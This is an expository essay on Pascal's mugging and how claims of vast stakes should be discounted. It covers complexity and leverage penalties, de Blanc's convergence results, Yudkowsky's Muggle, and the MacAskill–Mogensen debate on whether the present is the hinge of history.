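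Liars' preference for large numbers explains only a small part of why a promise to save a billion lives is less credible than a promise to save ten. Liars are five times as likely to promise a billion as ten, which divides the probability that the speaker is honest by about five. If every liar promised a billion, that probability would only halve again. The rest of the drop occurs because an honest speaker is hardly ever able to save a billion people. So the ease of exaggerating can't by itself justify a discount in proportion to size. The discount also needs the claim that almost nobody can affect so many people, which the leverage penalty turns into a rule.

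Hiller and Hasan argue that the request for the wallet is also evidence against the mugger's powers, since a being with such powers would hardly need Pascal's 10 livres. If con artists ask for wallets a million times as often as magicians do, the request divides the odds that the mugger has these powers by a million. But this factor is the same for every N, so the mugger can offset it by adding six zeros to N.

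### Short descriptions of enormous numbers

A more general reason to doubt the mugger is that his story is elaborate. A *complexity penalty* halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, or binary digit, in its shortest description. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, applies this penalty and measures complexity by the length of a computer program.

In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky first applies this penalty to a mugger who offers to save a googol (10^100) lives for five dollars. A full description of the offer would have to include the laws of the mugger's home universe and the state of mind that led him to make it. If that takes more than 332 bits, the penalty offsets the size of the promise, because 2^332 is about 10^100. Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's number isn't a problem either, since he would give a random person less than a 1-in-10^18 chance of having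 such powers.

The mugger could instead offer to save a googolplex lives, which is 10 to the power of a googol. For a lower probability to offset that number, the description would need more than three googol bits, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. But the rest of the story is almost unchanged, and "ten to the power of a googol" is only a few words longer than "a googol". If the change adds 20 bits to the description, the probability falls by a factor of about a million, while the number of lives gains about a googol digits.

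*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* gives a real example of a large number with a short description. Fabrice Bellard wrote a 475-byte program that calculates the prime 2^6,972,593 − 1, which has over two million digits. The program is 3,800 bits long, but a penalty large enough to offset the number would need almost seven million bits. The essay raises the possibility that this is just an accident of language, since other languages would need long descriptions for numbers that ours describes briefly. It suggests that the average description of 3^^^^3 across languages might be 3^^^^3 symbols long.

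That can't be right for any language general enough to express every program, because such a language can also express a translator from ordinary arithmetic. Its shortest description of a number is therefore longer than ours by at most the length of the translator. Anyone can also write N in binary with about log₂N digits. For a number with no pattern, this is about as short as a description can be, and a penalty that halves the probability for each digit multiplies it by about 1/N. A complexity penalty therefore discounts most numbers roughly in proportion to their size. It fails for the few that have short descriptions, and a mugger will use one of those.

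Yudkowsky also considered penalising hypotheses for the computing time or memory they require. This would defeat the mugger's argument, but he doubted that such a penalty was correct. Simulating real galaxies takes far more computation than simulating lights on a painted backdrop, but that is a poor reason to think the galaxies aren't real.

### Probabilities that sum to one

Ordinary probability theory may seem to force the discount already, because the probabilities of all the possible values of N can't sum to more than one. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, P(N) apparently has to fall below 1/N.

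This is correct if P(N) never rises as N grows. Then each probability from P(1) to P(N) is at least P(N), so N × P(N) can't exceed their sum, which is at most one. But a prior doesn't have to fall steadily. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/2 to N = 10, 1/4 to N = 100, 1/8 to N = 1,000 and so on, and zero to every other number. These probabilities sum to one, but the probability of a million is 1/64, so N × P(N) is 15,625, and this product rises fivefold with each extra zero. A complexity penalty produces an uneven prior like this because a round number is easier to describe than its neighbours.

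A prior can fall steadily and still have an infinite expected value, as some power laws do. If P(N) = 1/(N(N + 1)) for each positive integer N, the probabilities sum to one and N × P(N) is always less than one. But the expected value is the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit.

The probabilities that a speaker is honest after making different promises can add up to more than one, unlike the probabilities, before he speaks, that he will make each promise honestly. There can therefore be a minimum probability of honesty that holds for every promise, although *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that there can't, because infinitely many such probabilities would add up to infinity. The chance that a speaker is honest if he promises ten lives and the chance that he is honest if he promises a billion can both be 1 in 1,001, as in the first row of the table, if liars split their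 promises in the same way as the honest speaker.

### Expected values that never settle

An agent that relies on a complexity penalty has trouble even if no mugger turns up, because it must consider every possibility, whether or not anyone mentions it. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves this for an agent that chooses an input to an unknown environment, which returns a number. The agent's *utility function* assigns a value to each possible result. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits what it has seen so far, and each probability is at least as large as the value given by some computable function. If the utility function is computable and unbounded, meaning that there is no limit to how good or bad a result can be, then the expected utility of any untried input is undefined.

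The proof begins with a list of all possible programs. Let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs produces. B(n) grows so fast that no computable function stays above it forever. The floor is computable, so one divided by the floor is too, and B(n) overtakes it infinitely often. Each time, de Blanc can construct a hypothesis whose utility, ignoring its sign, is at least one divided by its probability, so the product of the two is at least 1 or at most −1. A sum with infinitely many such terms doesn't converge, so the agent can't determine whether paying the mugger is better than refusing.

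de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and compare whole policies. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined, and if it has no lower limit either, it is always undefined. This version assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc compares to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. He lists several ways out, including a utility function of some other kind and a smaller set of hypotheses. The simplest is a bounded utility function, which always gives a finite answer.

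Discounting by size also avoids the theorem, because it violates the condition that probabilities have a computable floor. Suppose the agent lowers each hypothesis's probability in proportion to the utility at stake. To find out how far to lower it, the agent has to run the program, and no general method can tell in advance whether a program will finish. So there is no computable floor. (A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?* complains that de Blanc's condition requires a computable number for every program, even those that turn out not to be meaningful hypotheses.) If the agent has only a few possible actions, a proportional discount on top of a complexity penalty makes each expected utility finite. But the agent's beliefs about the world then depend on what it cares about, which needs some justification beyond producing finite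 values.

### Splitting one offer into many

Splitting an offer into smaller ones can change the decision of someone who discounts promises in proportion to their size. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argued for a proportional discount over a steeper one on the grounds that splitting would not have this effect. Suppose a woman gives a promise of $1,000 a 1-in-100 chance of being kept and discounts other promises in proportion to their size, so that every promise is worth $10 to her. A stranger asks for $20 and promises $2 million. She gives this a 1-in-200,000 chance, expects $10 and refuses. He then asks for a penny 2,000 times, promising $1,000 each time. The total price and reward are the same, but she now expects $10 for every penny and accepts every offer. If credibility depends only on the size of the reward, she can avoid this inconsistency only by giving every promise the same probability,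 and then the mugger can win her over by promising more.

The essay may have meant a different rule, in which credibility also rises in proportion to the price. That would explain why its agent with a constant of 0.9 refuses every offer and its agent with a constant of 1.1 accepts every offer. Splitting would then make no difference. But the rule would also make a stranger who asked for $2,000 a hundred times as credible as one who asked for $20 and promised the same reward, which no sensible listener would believe.

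Hiller and Hasan use a kind of splitting against a Pascal whose discount is roughly proportional to the size of the promise. Pascal gives a promise of x days of bliss a probability of 1/(1,000,000 × (x + 1,000)), which seems to make every offer worthless. The mugger then says that whenever he would promise x days, 2^x colleagues are silently promising x days each. Pascal discounts each promise separately, so his expected total becomes infinite. He avoids this by switching to a much steeper discount, and the mugger complains that Pascal made it up to avoid paying.

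A listener can avoid both traps by judging the promises as a single claim, whether the discount is proportional or steeper, so splitting promises gives no reason to prefer a proportional discount. The essay adds that a proportional discounter can lose only a limited amount, because they will learn from broken promises. But anyone who responds to evidence will learn from them, and a mugger who promises to pay tomorrow can collect all the pennies today, before any promise is broken.

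### Rewards for refusing

A familiar answer to Pascal's original wager is that for every god who rewards belief, one can imagine another who admits only atheists to heaven, so the infinite rewards seem to cancel out. Hiller and Hasan give the same answer to the mugger. Another stranger in the alley might reward Pascal with 1,000 quadrillion happy days for keeping his wallet. They argue that Pascal has no reason to expect more overall from the outlandish possible outcomes of paying than from those of refusing. Ordinary small risks don't cancel this way. Driving a car is more likely to worsen climate change than to lessen it, so even a tiny risk still counts.

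Yudkowsky had already seen the difficulty that finite rewards have to cancel exactly. Suppose Pascal gives a probability of 10^-16 to receiving 10^18 happy days if he pays, and a probability 2% lower to receiving them if he refuses. The difference is worth two happy days, so he should hand over a wallet worth one. If refusing is instead 2% more likely to bring the reward, he can keep his wallet, but the mugger could add zeros to the reward until refusing was worth any sacrifice.

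Ignorance doesn't guarantee such an exact balance. A man who says he will reward payment has provided some evidence, even if it is very weak or points the other way. Pairing each outlandish outcome with an opposite one doesn't help either when there are infinitely many of them, because if the sums don't converge, different pairings can give different totals. So the reply explains why a sensible person isn't tempted by the mugger's offer, but it doesn't fix the calculation. A discount for size does more, because it also makes the remaining difference small.

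Cancellation is even less convincing when the claim doesn't depend on a stranger's word. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), a mugger in a pub asks for a pint, and the argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic, if minute, chances that everyday actions will affect it. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of these chances cancel too. That is easier to believe of a pint of beer than of the asteroid search, which is more likely to prevent an impact than to cause one. The model of the thousand liars also fits such cases badly, because the listener can check the asteroid's orbit and the number of stars, even if a fundraiser or someone warning about AI might gain from quoting a large figure.

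## The leverage penalty and the evidence that can overcome it

Discounting the 10^24 lives that asteroid research might protect requires a reason to lower P(N) that would hold even if everyone told the truth. The economist Robin Hanson suggested one in 2007, in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post *Pascal's Mugging*. The pseudonymous writer Gwern illustrates it in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* with a stranger who threatens to harm 20 quadrillion people unless one particular person pays him. Even if the threat is real, only one of those 20 quadrillion people is the person he asks. Someone who considers herself a random member of the population should therefore start with about a 1-in-20-quadrillion chance of being that person. Multiplying that chance by 20 quadrillion lives gives one expected life, and the result would be the same if the stranger named a larger number.

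A *leverage penalty* is a prior that lowers the probability of being able to affect N people in proportion to N. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's Mugging* puts the chance of having power over 10^n people at roughly 1 in 10^n. Hanson tries to justify this penalty by counting people.

### Counting the people in charge

The argument also holds when more than one person has a decisive say in someone's fate. Suppose a universe contains a million people, and at most k people have a decisive say in any one person's fate. If we draw a line from each decider to each person whose fate she decides, at most k lines reach each person, so there are at most k million lines in total. Someone who decides the fate of X people accounts for X lines, so at most (k million)/X people can be in that position. The chance that a random person is one of them is therefore at most k/X, whatever the size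 of the universe. For example, if k is 100 and X is 10,000, the chance is at most 1 in 100.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky in effect sets k to 100. He calls someone solely responsible for an event only if the causal chain includes no more than ten people's decisions, so at most ten people can be solely responsible for the same event. He says a decision controls a person's fate only if about ten decisions of similar importance would determine, to within 50%, how well things turn out for that person. With up to ten people solely responsible for each of ten decisions, at most 100 people can be solely responsible for one person's fate, so a random person has at most a 100/X chance of being solely responsible for the fate of X people.

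These definitions exclude a lot of real influence because it passes through so many other decisions. For example, a man who catches a bus instead of walking may change who meets whom and eventually who is born, so almost everyone affects huge numbers of future people in some way. The count becomes less strict when many people share the same power. If a cheap weapon allowed any of ten billion people to destroy civilisation, each of them would have power over everyone's fate, and k would have to be at least ten billion.

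Another difficulty is that a stranger can threaten things other than people. In the 2007 discussion, one participant pointed out that the stranger could threaten to fill a factory farm with an enormous number of pigs. If the person he asks can't regard herself as a randomly chosen pig, the number of pigs doesn't make it any less likely that she would be the one asked. The same goes for a threat to torture one person for N years. Yudkowsky's remedy is to count the nodes in a network of causes and effects, whether or not they are people. This covers pigs and extra years of life, but it makes the argument less convincing, because it is much stranger to ask which node one might have been than which person.

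Gwern adds that the count fails if there are infinitely many people. Each person could then control a separate group of a billion, with only one person deciding each fate. Cosmologists have proposed infinite universes, and Gwern thinks a theory of rationality shouldn't depend on whether they are right. Yudkowsky suggests that if the count fails only with infinity, infinity may be the problem. A better reply is that influence may have a limited range. If nobody can affect anyone more than a billion light years away, almost all the lines of influence in a large enough region begin and end inside it, so the count still works there.

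### Which observers to count

Few people can have great leverage, but inferring from this that I probably don't relies on the *self-sampling assumption*. This is the rule that I should reason as if I were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist in my reference class, the group I consider myself drawn from, such as all humans or all conscious beings. Under the rival *self-indication assumption*, I should also give more probability to worlds with more observers, in proportion to their number, because I had more chances to exist in them.

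Suppose a fair coin decided whether to create a world of ten people or a world of ten billion. In either world, one person holds a lever that determines everyone's fate. A woman wakes up holding the lever and doesn't know how many other people there are.

Under self-sampling, she had a 1-in-10 chance of getting the lever in the small world and a 1-in-10-billion chance in the large one. Having it is therefore billion-to-one evidence that she is in the small world. Each world contributes ten expected lives, so she should act as if the lever affected 20 people.

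Under self-indication, she should have thought the large world was a billion times more likely before she noticed the lever. This exactly offsets the evidence from having the lever, so the two worlds are now equally likely. The lever therefore affects about five billion people in expectation, and the penalty disappears.

According to one participant in the debate, Hanson himself favours self-indication. But if two physical theories fit the data equally well and one implies a trillion times as many observers, a believer in self-indication should be almost certain of that theory before anyone runs the experiment that would decide between them. Self-sampling also has a problem, because its answers depend on the choice of reference class and nobody has found an agreed way to choose one.

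The question is unsettled, so it would be rash to rely entirely on either assumption. If the woman gives the self-indication answer 1% of the weight, the expected number of lives rises from 20 to about 50 million. Justifying a billionfold penalty requires near-certainty about a disputed rule of reasoning, which is much more than most people who cite the penalty could honestly claim.

### Bystanders

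A reader of *Pascal's Muggle* asked what bystanders should believe. Suppose a stranger offers to save N lives if a woman gives him five dollars, and twenty other people overhear. He hasn't asked them for anything, so they seem to have no leverage and seem free to believe him. But if one of them paid in her place, the chance of success would apparently fall by a factor of N.

The puzzle disappears once the bystanders consider their own position. If a universe of N people contains one such offer and twenty witnesses, a random person has a 20/N chance of being a witness. That is only twenty times the 1/N chance of being in the woman's position, so the bystanders should be almost as sceptical as she is.

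Another reader replied with a story about a lottery, retold here with smaller numbers. A planet of a trillion people holds a lottery with one winner. On the same day, pranksters dressed as lottery officials visit one person in a million and steal their identity cards. A man dressed as an official comes to Catherine's door, says she has won and asks for her card. Pranksters make a million visits and real officials make one, so the odds are a million to one that he is a prankster. A neighbour who sees him arrive should give the same odds, although she has nothing to gain or lose.

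The odds against an offer being real depend on how many false offers there are for each real one, and they grow with the population only because pranksters visit a fixed share of it while there is always one winner. If the prize were instead N happy years for one person on a planet of a thousand, increasing N would not increase the number of pranks. The reader who told the story concluded that a clever enough mugger could probably evade the penalty this way.

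### The Muggle objection

Yudkowsky's Muggle is named after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books. A stranger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the Muggle replies that his chance of affecting so many people is about one in a googolplex. The stranger's clothes turn into black robes with galaxies glittering inside them. A hole edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. The Muggle now accepts that the stranger has extraordinary powers, but is still absolutely sure that the stranger won't save a googolplex people.

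By the Muggle's own prior, he is right. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to one takes more than three googol bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimates that a person's visual system passes on roughly a megabit per second after early processing, which is about 3 × 10^15 bits in a century. A single bit could be decisive only if it practically never occurred unless the claim were true, and no sense organ is that reliable. If every bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, a century of them can't support a likelihood ratio above about 10^(4 × 10^16) to one. Yudkowsky generously allows 10^(10^26) to one, which is still far short of a googolplex, or 10^(10^100). Long before the evidence became strong enough, the most likely explanation would be that the Muggle's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced a hallucination.

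In the second half of the story, the Muggle works at a physics institute, where a colleague shows him some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data. He notices that if the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to run enough computations for a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if humanity destroys itself first, so people alive today could affect a googolplex others. He concludes that the equations must be false.

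His colleague suggests that the equations could be right if her actions balanced so exactly that they made no difference to the future. The Muggle answers that only about a hundred billion people will have lived before the future is settled, so each probably has at least a ten-trillionth of the influence over it. Dividing a googolplex by ten trillion barely changes it. This is the more damaging half of the objection. Most people can accept a rule that makes them dismiss wizards, but it is much harder to accept one that lets them reject well-tested physics because they dislike its consequences for population.

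### Evidence of being an early human

Yudkowsky replies that the futures people actually discuss are far smaller than a googolplex. About 10^80 atoms lie within humanity's reach, and he uses the same number as a very loose estimate of future centuries of life. He supposes that 10^11 early humans share responsibility for this future, and he again allows ten decisive occasions for each fate. The counting argument then gives a prior of

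10^11 × 10 / 10^80 = 10^-68

Overcoming this takes 226 bits, because 2^226 is about 10^68. That is well within what a brain can receive. A person only needs experiences that are 10^68 times more probable for an early human than for someone else. If almost all of the 10^80 centuries of life belong to beings in distant galaxies, few of whom have bodies like ours, then looking around an ordinary room on Earth is enough. (If there were 10^20 convincing simulations of early human life for every real one, an equal share of the future would still be about 10^49 centuries of life per person.)

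Yudkowsky says that, in general, a coherent person must believe her experiences are at least as improbable as her leverage is large. Most of the improbability comes from being an early human. Suppose only 10^4 people in history make a major contribution to the project that saves the future. A random early human has a one-in-ten-million chance of being one of them, which adds only about 23 bits to the 226 bits. Yudkowsky thinks the memory of clicking a donation button can provide those 23 bits of evidence.

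That memory shows that someone has donated, but not that the project works. If ten million people donate to projects they expect to save the world, and only 10,000 of them have chosen the right one, all ten million still remember clicking the button. The remaining evidence has to come from the project itself. A donor's experience gives her an enormous number of bits of evidence, enough to settle which planet she lives on, but very little evidence about whether her $100 will matter.

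Yudkowsky objects to a more modest approach, in which the donor counts herself among the many people who wrongly think they are important. If she dismisses every further argument as one that would also convince a deluded person, no evidence can change her mind. By the same reasoning, she should doubt that she is an early human, which is much rarer. This is a good objection to treating all evidence as worthless. But she can still ask how often people with similar evidence have been right, because false prophets can offer arguments and testimonials but can't change which planet she lives on.

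The 226-bit reply has a more serious gap. Someone can tell from ordinary experience that she is an early human rather than a later inhabitant of a vast civilisation, but she can't tell whether that civilisation will exist, since her room would look the same if humanity were about to die out. Suppose she starts out thinking that a future of 10^80 centuries of life and no future at all are equally likely. Under self-sampling, a random observer has a 1-in-10^69 chance of being an early human in the first case and is certain to be one in the second. Finding that she is one therefore favours extinction by 10^69 to one. Her expected future shrinks to about 10^11 centuries of life, roughly as many as people have already lived. This is a version of the doomsday argument.

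Self-indication cancels the doomsday argument just as it cancelled the evidence from the lever. But a person who adopts it also gives up the reason for the leverage penalty, so she never needed the 226 bits. A person who keeps self-sampling needs evidence that the large future will happen, and looking around a room doesn't provide any. Yudkowsky took the size of the future at face value and ended his essay worried that the penalty might imply something crazy about problems of this kind.

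### The climate objection

Gwern gives the more down-to-earth example of global warming. If the chance of affecting X people is 1/X, then humanity should start out believing that its chance of doing anything about global warming is one in hundreds of billions or trillions, because that many people may live with the results over the coming centuries and millennia. Someone can doubt that governments will act without being nearly that pessimistic.

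This is a good objection to using 1/X as a final estimate, but the counting argument gives a different number here because it limits how many people can each be in sole charge, and nobody is in sole charge of the climate. Suppose ten billion people share responsibility for the climate in which a trillion people will live. About one person in a hundred is then responsible, so a random person needs fewer than seven bits of evidence to think it as likely as not that she is one of them. Even the full odds of a trillion to one would take only 40 bits to overcome. A calendar and a record of carbon dioxide levels can show that she lives while people are changing the climate, if she accepts that ordinary experience can identify her place in history.

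The penalty also has no bearing on whether a particular treaty will work, which depends on politics and chemistry. The treaty is no less likely to succeed if its benefits would last another thousand years. Gwern's example is useful mainly as a warning against dividing by the number of people affected without considering anything else.

### How concern follows the evidence

The penalty changes how much the size of a claim matters, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose the prior probability of being able to save N lives is 1/N, so the odds against it are N − 1 to one. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of L multiplies the odds in favour by L. The probability becomes L/(L + N − 1), and the expected number of lives is

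N × L / (L + N − 1)

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Claim of 10 lives | Claim of 1 million lives | Claim of 1 trillion lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no evidence) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 10 | 500,000 | 1 million |

When the evidence is weak compared with the claim, the expected number of lives is close to L, whatever N is, so a speaker gains almost nothing by claiming more lives than his evidence can support. When the evidence is strong, the expected number is close to N, so a listener should care much more about a million people than about ten.

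The same calculation partly solves the Muggle's problem. Yudkowsky imagines a second listener who also refuses to believe that the stranger can save 3^^^3 lives. This listener would have put the chance of seeing a hole open in the sky that day at less than one in a billion. If the stranger's claim makes the sight likely, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of at least a billion. It raises the probability of the claim from 1/3^^^3 to a billion times that, which is still practically zero. But multiplying by 3^^^3 lives gives a billion expected lives for five dollars, so the listener pays. The result would be the same if the stranger had promised to save 3^^^4 lives.

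Yudkowsky finds this reasoning suspicious and too clever. The listener at least responds to what is happening in the sky, but he pays while almost completely certain that the money will do no good. If the stranger then asked for another five dollars, the listener would pay again with the same certainty.

Yudkowsky says that if the sky opened, he would instead conclude that his tiny prior had been a mistake and start listening carefully. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of 10^-100 and then sees evidence favouring it by ten billion to one. Mechanical updating would leave the probability at 10^-90, but Yudkowsky thinks the person should question both the evidence and the original number. Well-calibrated people should almost never end up in this situation, so being in it suggests an error somewhere.

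The stranger can object that if a hole in the sky would make Yudkowsky take the claim seriously, he can't really think it as unlikely as one in 3^^^3 now. Yudkowsky admits that he is being logically inconsistent, and blames the limits of his brain. A mathematician may give a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then raise it to 91% after thinking of a lemma that almost proves it. He couldn't have used the lemma before he thought of it. Yudkowsky says that he, likewise, can revise his prior this drastically only after seeing the evidence, not after imagining it.

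### Why the sums still need a complexity penalty

A leverage penalty isn't enough by itself. Yudkowsky imagines a listener who assigns a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3 to a stranger's offer to save 3^^^3 lives for five dollars. One expected life for five dollars is a bargain by most standards, but she asks whether he would save one five-hundredth as many people for a penny, and he agrees. The penalty makes this smaller claim 500 times more probable, so she still expects to save one life, and she pays the penny.

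She would also have trouble adding up all the possibilities. If she gives a probability of 1/N to saving N lives, 1/(N + 1) to saving N + 1 lives, and so on, each possibility adds one expected life, so the total is infinite.

The complexity penalty solves this by giving simpler universes larger shares of the total probability. The leverage penalty then divides each universe's share among its inhabitants. In the table's example, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each universe has a thousand times as many people as the one before, and one person in each controls everyone's fate.

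| Population N | Share of probability | Expected lives, complexity penalty only | Expected lives, leverage penalty only | Expected lives, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1/2 | 500 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 million | 1/4 | 250,000 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 billion | 1/8 | 125 million | 1 | 1/8 |
| Total if the series continues forever | 1 | infinite | infinite | 1 |

The expected number of fates a person decides is finite for any set of finite universes. If at most k people decide each person's fate, the average person in each universe decides at most k fates, so the average across universes is also at most k. Evidence can raise the expected number for a particular person but can't make it infinite.

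Yudkowsky also asked whether any real state of affairs could match these probabilities. He imagined a multiverse containing every universe a program could generate, in which simpler universes are more real and each universe's realness is divided among its parts. He called this realness "magical reality fluid" so that nobody, including him, would mistake the phrase for an explanation. The multiverse shows that the two penalties are compatible, but not that either is correct, and dividing each universe's share among its inhabitants is the self-sampling assumption again. If every inhabitant had the universe's full share, as under self-indication, the totals would be infinite. Yudkowsky first called the problem semi-open, then edited the essay to call it wide open.

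### The exchange of 2017

In December 2017, a critic on LessWrong argued that nobody really believes in the leverage penalty. Suppose the sky has opened and the stranger adds that, if he is telling the truth about the 3^^^3 lives, some other surprising claim is also true. Later, a third party offers the listener a bet on that other claim. Most people would think the stranger had told them something useful and might take the bet at good enough odds. Someone who sincerely believed that the probability he was telling the truth was near 1/3^^^3 would ignore what he had said.

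The critic also rejected Yudkowsky's excuse about limited brains. A mathematician can't use a lemma he hasn't thought of, but anyone who has read the story has already thought about the hole in the sky. Suppose a listener decides that seeing it would lead her to give the stranger's claim a 1-in-1,000 probability, and that she has a one-in-a-trillion chance of seeing it. The probability she gives the claim now must then be at least the product of the two, 10^-15. She could avoid this only by treating the sight itself as almost infinitely improbable, but drugs and mental illness alone make it more likely than that. The critic seems to be right that a person can't hold a prior of 1/3^^^3 while admitting that a miracle would change her mind.

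The critic's remaining argument concerns policies. Suppose there are 3^^^3 copies of a woman, and a stranger will approach one of them. If that copy refuses to pay him five dollars, he will kill all the others, who never experience anything unusual. The copy he approaches can reason that she was very unlikely to be the one. But if the woman chooses in advance what all her copies will do, this improbability no longer matters, because one of them is certain to meet the stranger. The stakes are then 3^^^3 lives multiplied by the probability that such a world exists, without dividing by 3^^^3.

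In a follow-up, *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, the critic adds that the argument for the penalty gives no reason to expect a finite population. In the table above, the average person has limited leverage, but the expected population is infinite. If each life counts equally, the value of a policy for everyone may not converge to any number, just as the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … does not. The critic's solution is to limit how much anything can matter.

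Two days after the critic's first post, another contributor called the leverage penalty a crude hack but still defended refusing the stranger. Muggers carry guns because people hand money to muggers who have guns, and they would carry bananas if that also got them paid. In the same way, a person who pays anyone who names a huge number will attract people who name huge numbers. She can safely pay after the sky opens, because producing such a sight must cost the stranger more than five dollars.

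The critic replied that hardly anyone makes such offers, and that this reasoning doesn't work for someone who counts all 3^^^3 lives equally, because the trouble caused by a few thousand fraudsters is trivial compared with even a tiny chance of saving 3^^^3 people. That is correct if the chance doesn't depend on the number. The defence is much stronger for claims of ordinary size, where it gives a good reason not to reward people for naming larger figures. The defender exempted numbers that a listener can check, and thought it reasonable to care much more about 20,000 birds than about 2,000 if the count was sound.

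## The prior against living at the most influential time

Whether people alive today have special power over those who may one day live across the galaxy is much harder to find out than roughly how many stars it contains. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought they do, and called the present the hinge of history. MacAskill describes two views that would support him. One is that humanity is passing through a short period of unusually high extinction risk and will be much safer if it survives. The other, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is that people will soon build an AI far more capable than themselves, and its values will determine the whole future.

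### The million most influential people

MacAskill defines the *influentialness* of a time as the expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. He leaves out investment because he wants to know whether altruists should give now or save. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so saving looks better unless today's opportunities are exceptional. The definition also depends on what people know, so a hunter-gatherer who could have redirected all of later history, but had no way of knowing it, was not influential in this sense.

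The claim he tests is that we are among the most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number. He sets the prior by the self-sampling assumption, so a person's chance of being among the top m of n people in any respect is m/n. Settling just 0.1% of the galaxy's 100 billion stars, with 10^16 lives around each, would produce 10^24 people, or a trillion trillion. The chance of being among the million most influential is then

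10^6 / 10^24 = 10^-18

or one in a million trillion. MacAskill compares this to dealing three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is still just 1 in 100 million.

MacAskill doubts that any available evidence could overcome such odds. Under reasonable assumptions, a clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a likelihood ratio of about three, and statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. Raising the probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 would take a ratio of about 10 million, or 23 bits. The arguments about extinction and AI are informal, concern future events and have had few outside critics, so he sees little reason to count them as stronger evidence than one good trial.

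He also thinks the conclusion should make us suspect our reasoning. Every order of a shuffled deck has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, but a random-looking order gives no reason to doubt that someone shuffled it. A deck in perfect order does give a reason, because an unshuffled deck would look like that. In the same way, bad reasoning could easily lead people to believe they are among the most influential people who will ever live. Current events are more vivid than past or future ones, and people who want more done about extinction have a motive to overrate the danger. More than two thousand years ago, the philosopher Li Si told the ruler of Qin that his chance to conquer his rivals was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

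MacAskill's earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), quantifies this suspicion. If one of the past hundred centuries would have seemed decisive to the people living in it, then seeming decisive is evidence with a likelihood ratio of at most 100. A ratio of 100 would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. MacAskill's own estimate for the present century was between 0.1% and 1%, which he called "very made-up". This argument about false alarms is convincing, but the discount doesn't grow with the size of the future, because a century that wrongly seems decisive for a billion people could as easily seem decisive for a trillion.

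MacAskill accepts that some facts about the present are strong evidence of unusual influence. Civilisation is still small and confined to one planet, and its economy is growing at a rate that can't last. Even at 2% a year, growth for 10,000 years would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but not necessarily now. This removes most of the original discount. If there is an even chance that the million most influential people will be among the next 500 billion, a random member of that larger group has a one-in-a-million chance of being one of them, which is a trillion times MacAskill's starting figure.

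### Mogensen's reply

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) argues that MacAskill tested the wrong claim. MacAskill's version assumes that a vast number of people will live. Parfit's point was that they may not, because humanity might destroy itself first. If we knew MacAskill's version was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, since it couldn't happen.

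One could repair the definition by requiring only that the expected number of future people be vast. That makes it tempting to put the expected number into the formula, as the 2019 post seemed to do. The post derived an expected million centuries from a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years, and so a one-in-a-million chance that this century is the most influential.

Mogensen shows why this is wrong. Let N be the number of people alive now or later, counted in millions. If N = n, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1/n. To get the overall chance, we multiply 1/n by the probability of each possible n and add up the results:

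P(being in the top million) = Σ P(N = n) × 1/n = E(1/N)

This is E(1/N), the average of 1/N. It can be far larger than 1/E(N), one divided by the average of N, because vast futures dominate E(N) even if they are unlikely, while short futures dominate E(1/N).

In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. In that case N is 7,700, which contributes

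0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1.3 × 10^-5

or about 1 in 77,000. The other 90% can only add to this. The prior is therefore at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

William Kiely had made a similar point in the comments on the 2019 post. He added, as a check, that the chance that this century is the most influential of those remaining can't be lower than the chance that it is the last. The table shows Mogensen's example, with 10^24 people in the other 90% of cases, followed by two of Kiely's that count centuries instead of people.

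| Possible futures | Chance by 1/E(N) | Chance by E(1/N) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance that this generation is the last, 90% chance of 10^24 people | about 1 in 10^18 | about 1 in 77,000 |
| 1% extinction risk in each century, for at most 1,000 centuries | 1% | 4.65% |
| 10% chance that this century is the last, 90% chance of 1,000 centuries | 0.11% | 10.09% |

The correction holds even under the self-indication assumption, which MacAskill accepts. That assumption weights each possible future by its population, and the weighted average of 1/N is exactly 1/E(N). But this figure applies only to someone who doesn't yet know when she lives. Once she learns that she belongs to the present generation, the weights cancel and the chance that this generation is the last returns to 10%, so her chance of being in the top million is again at least 1 in 77,000.

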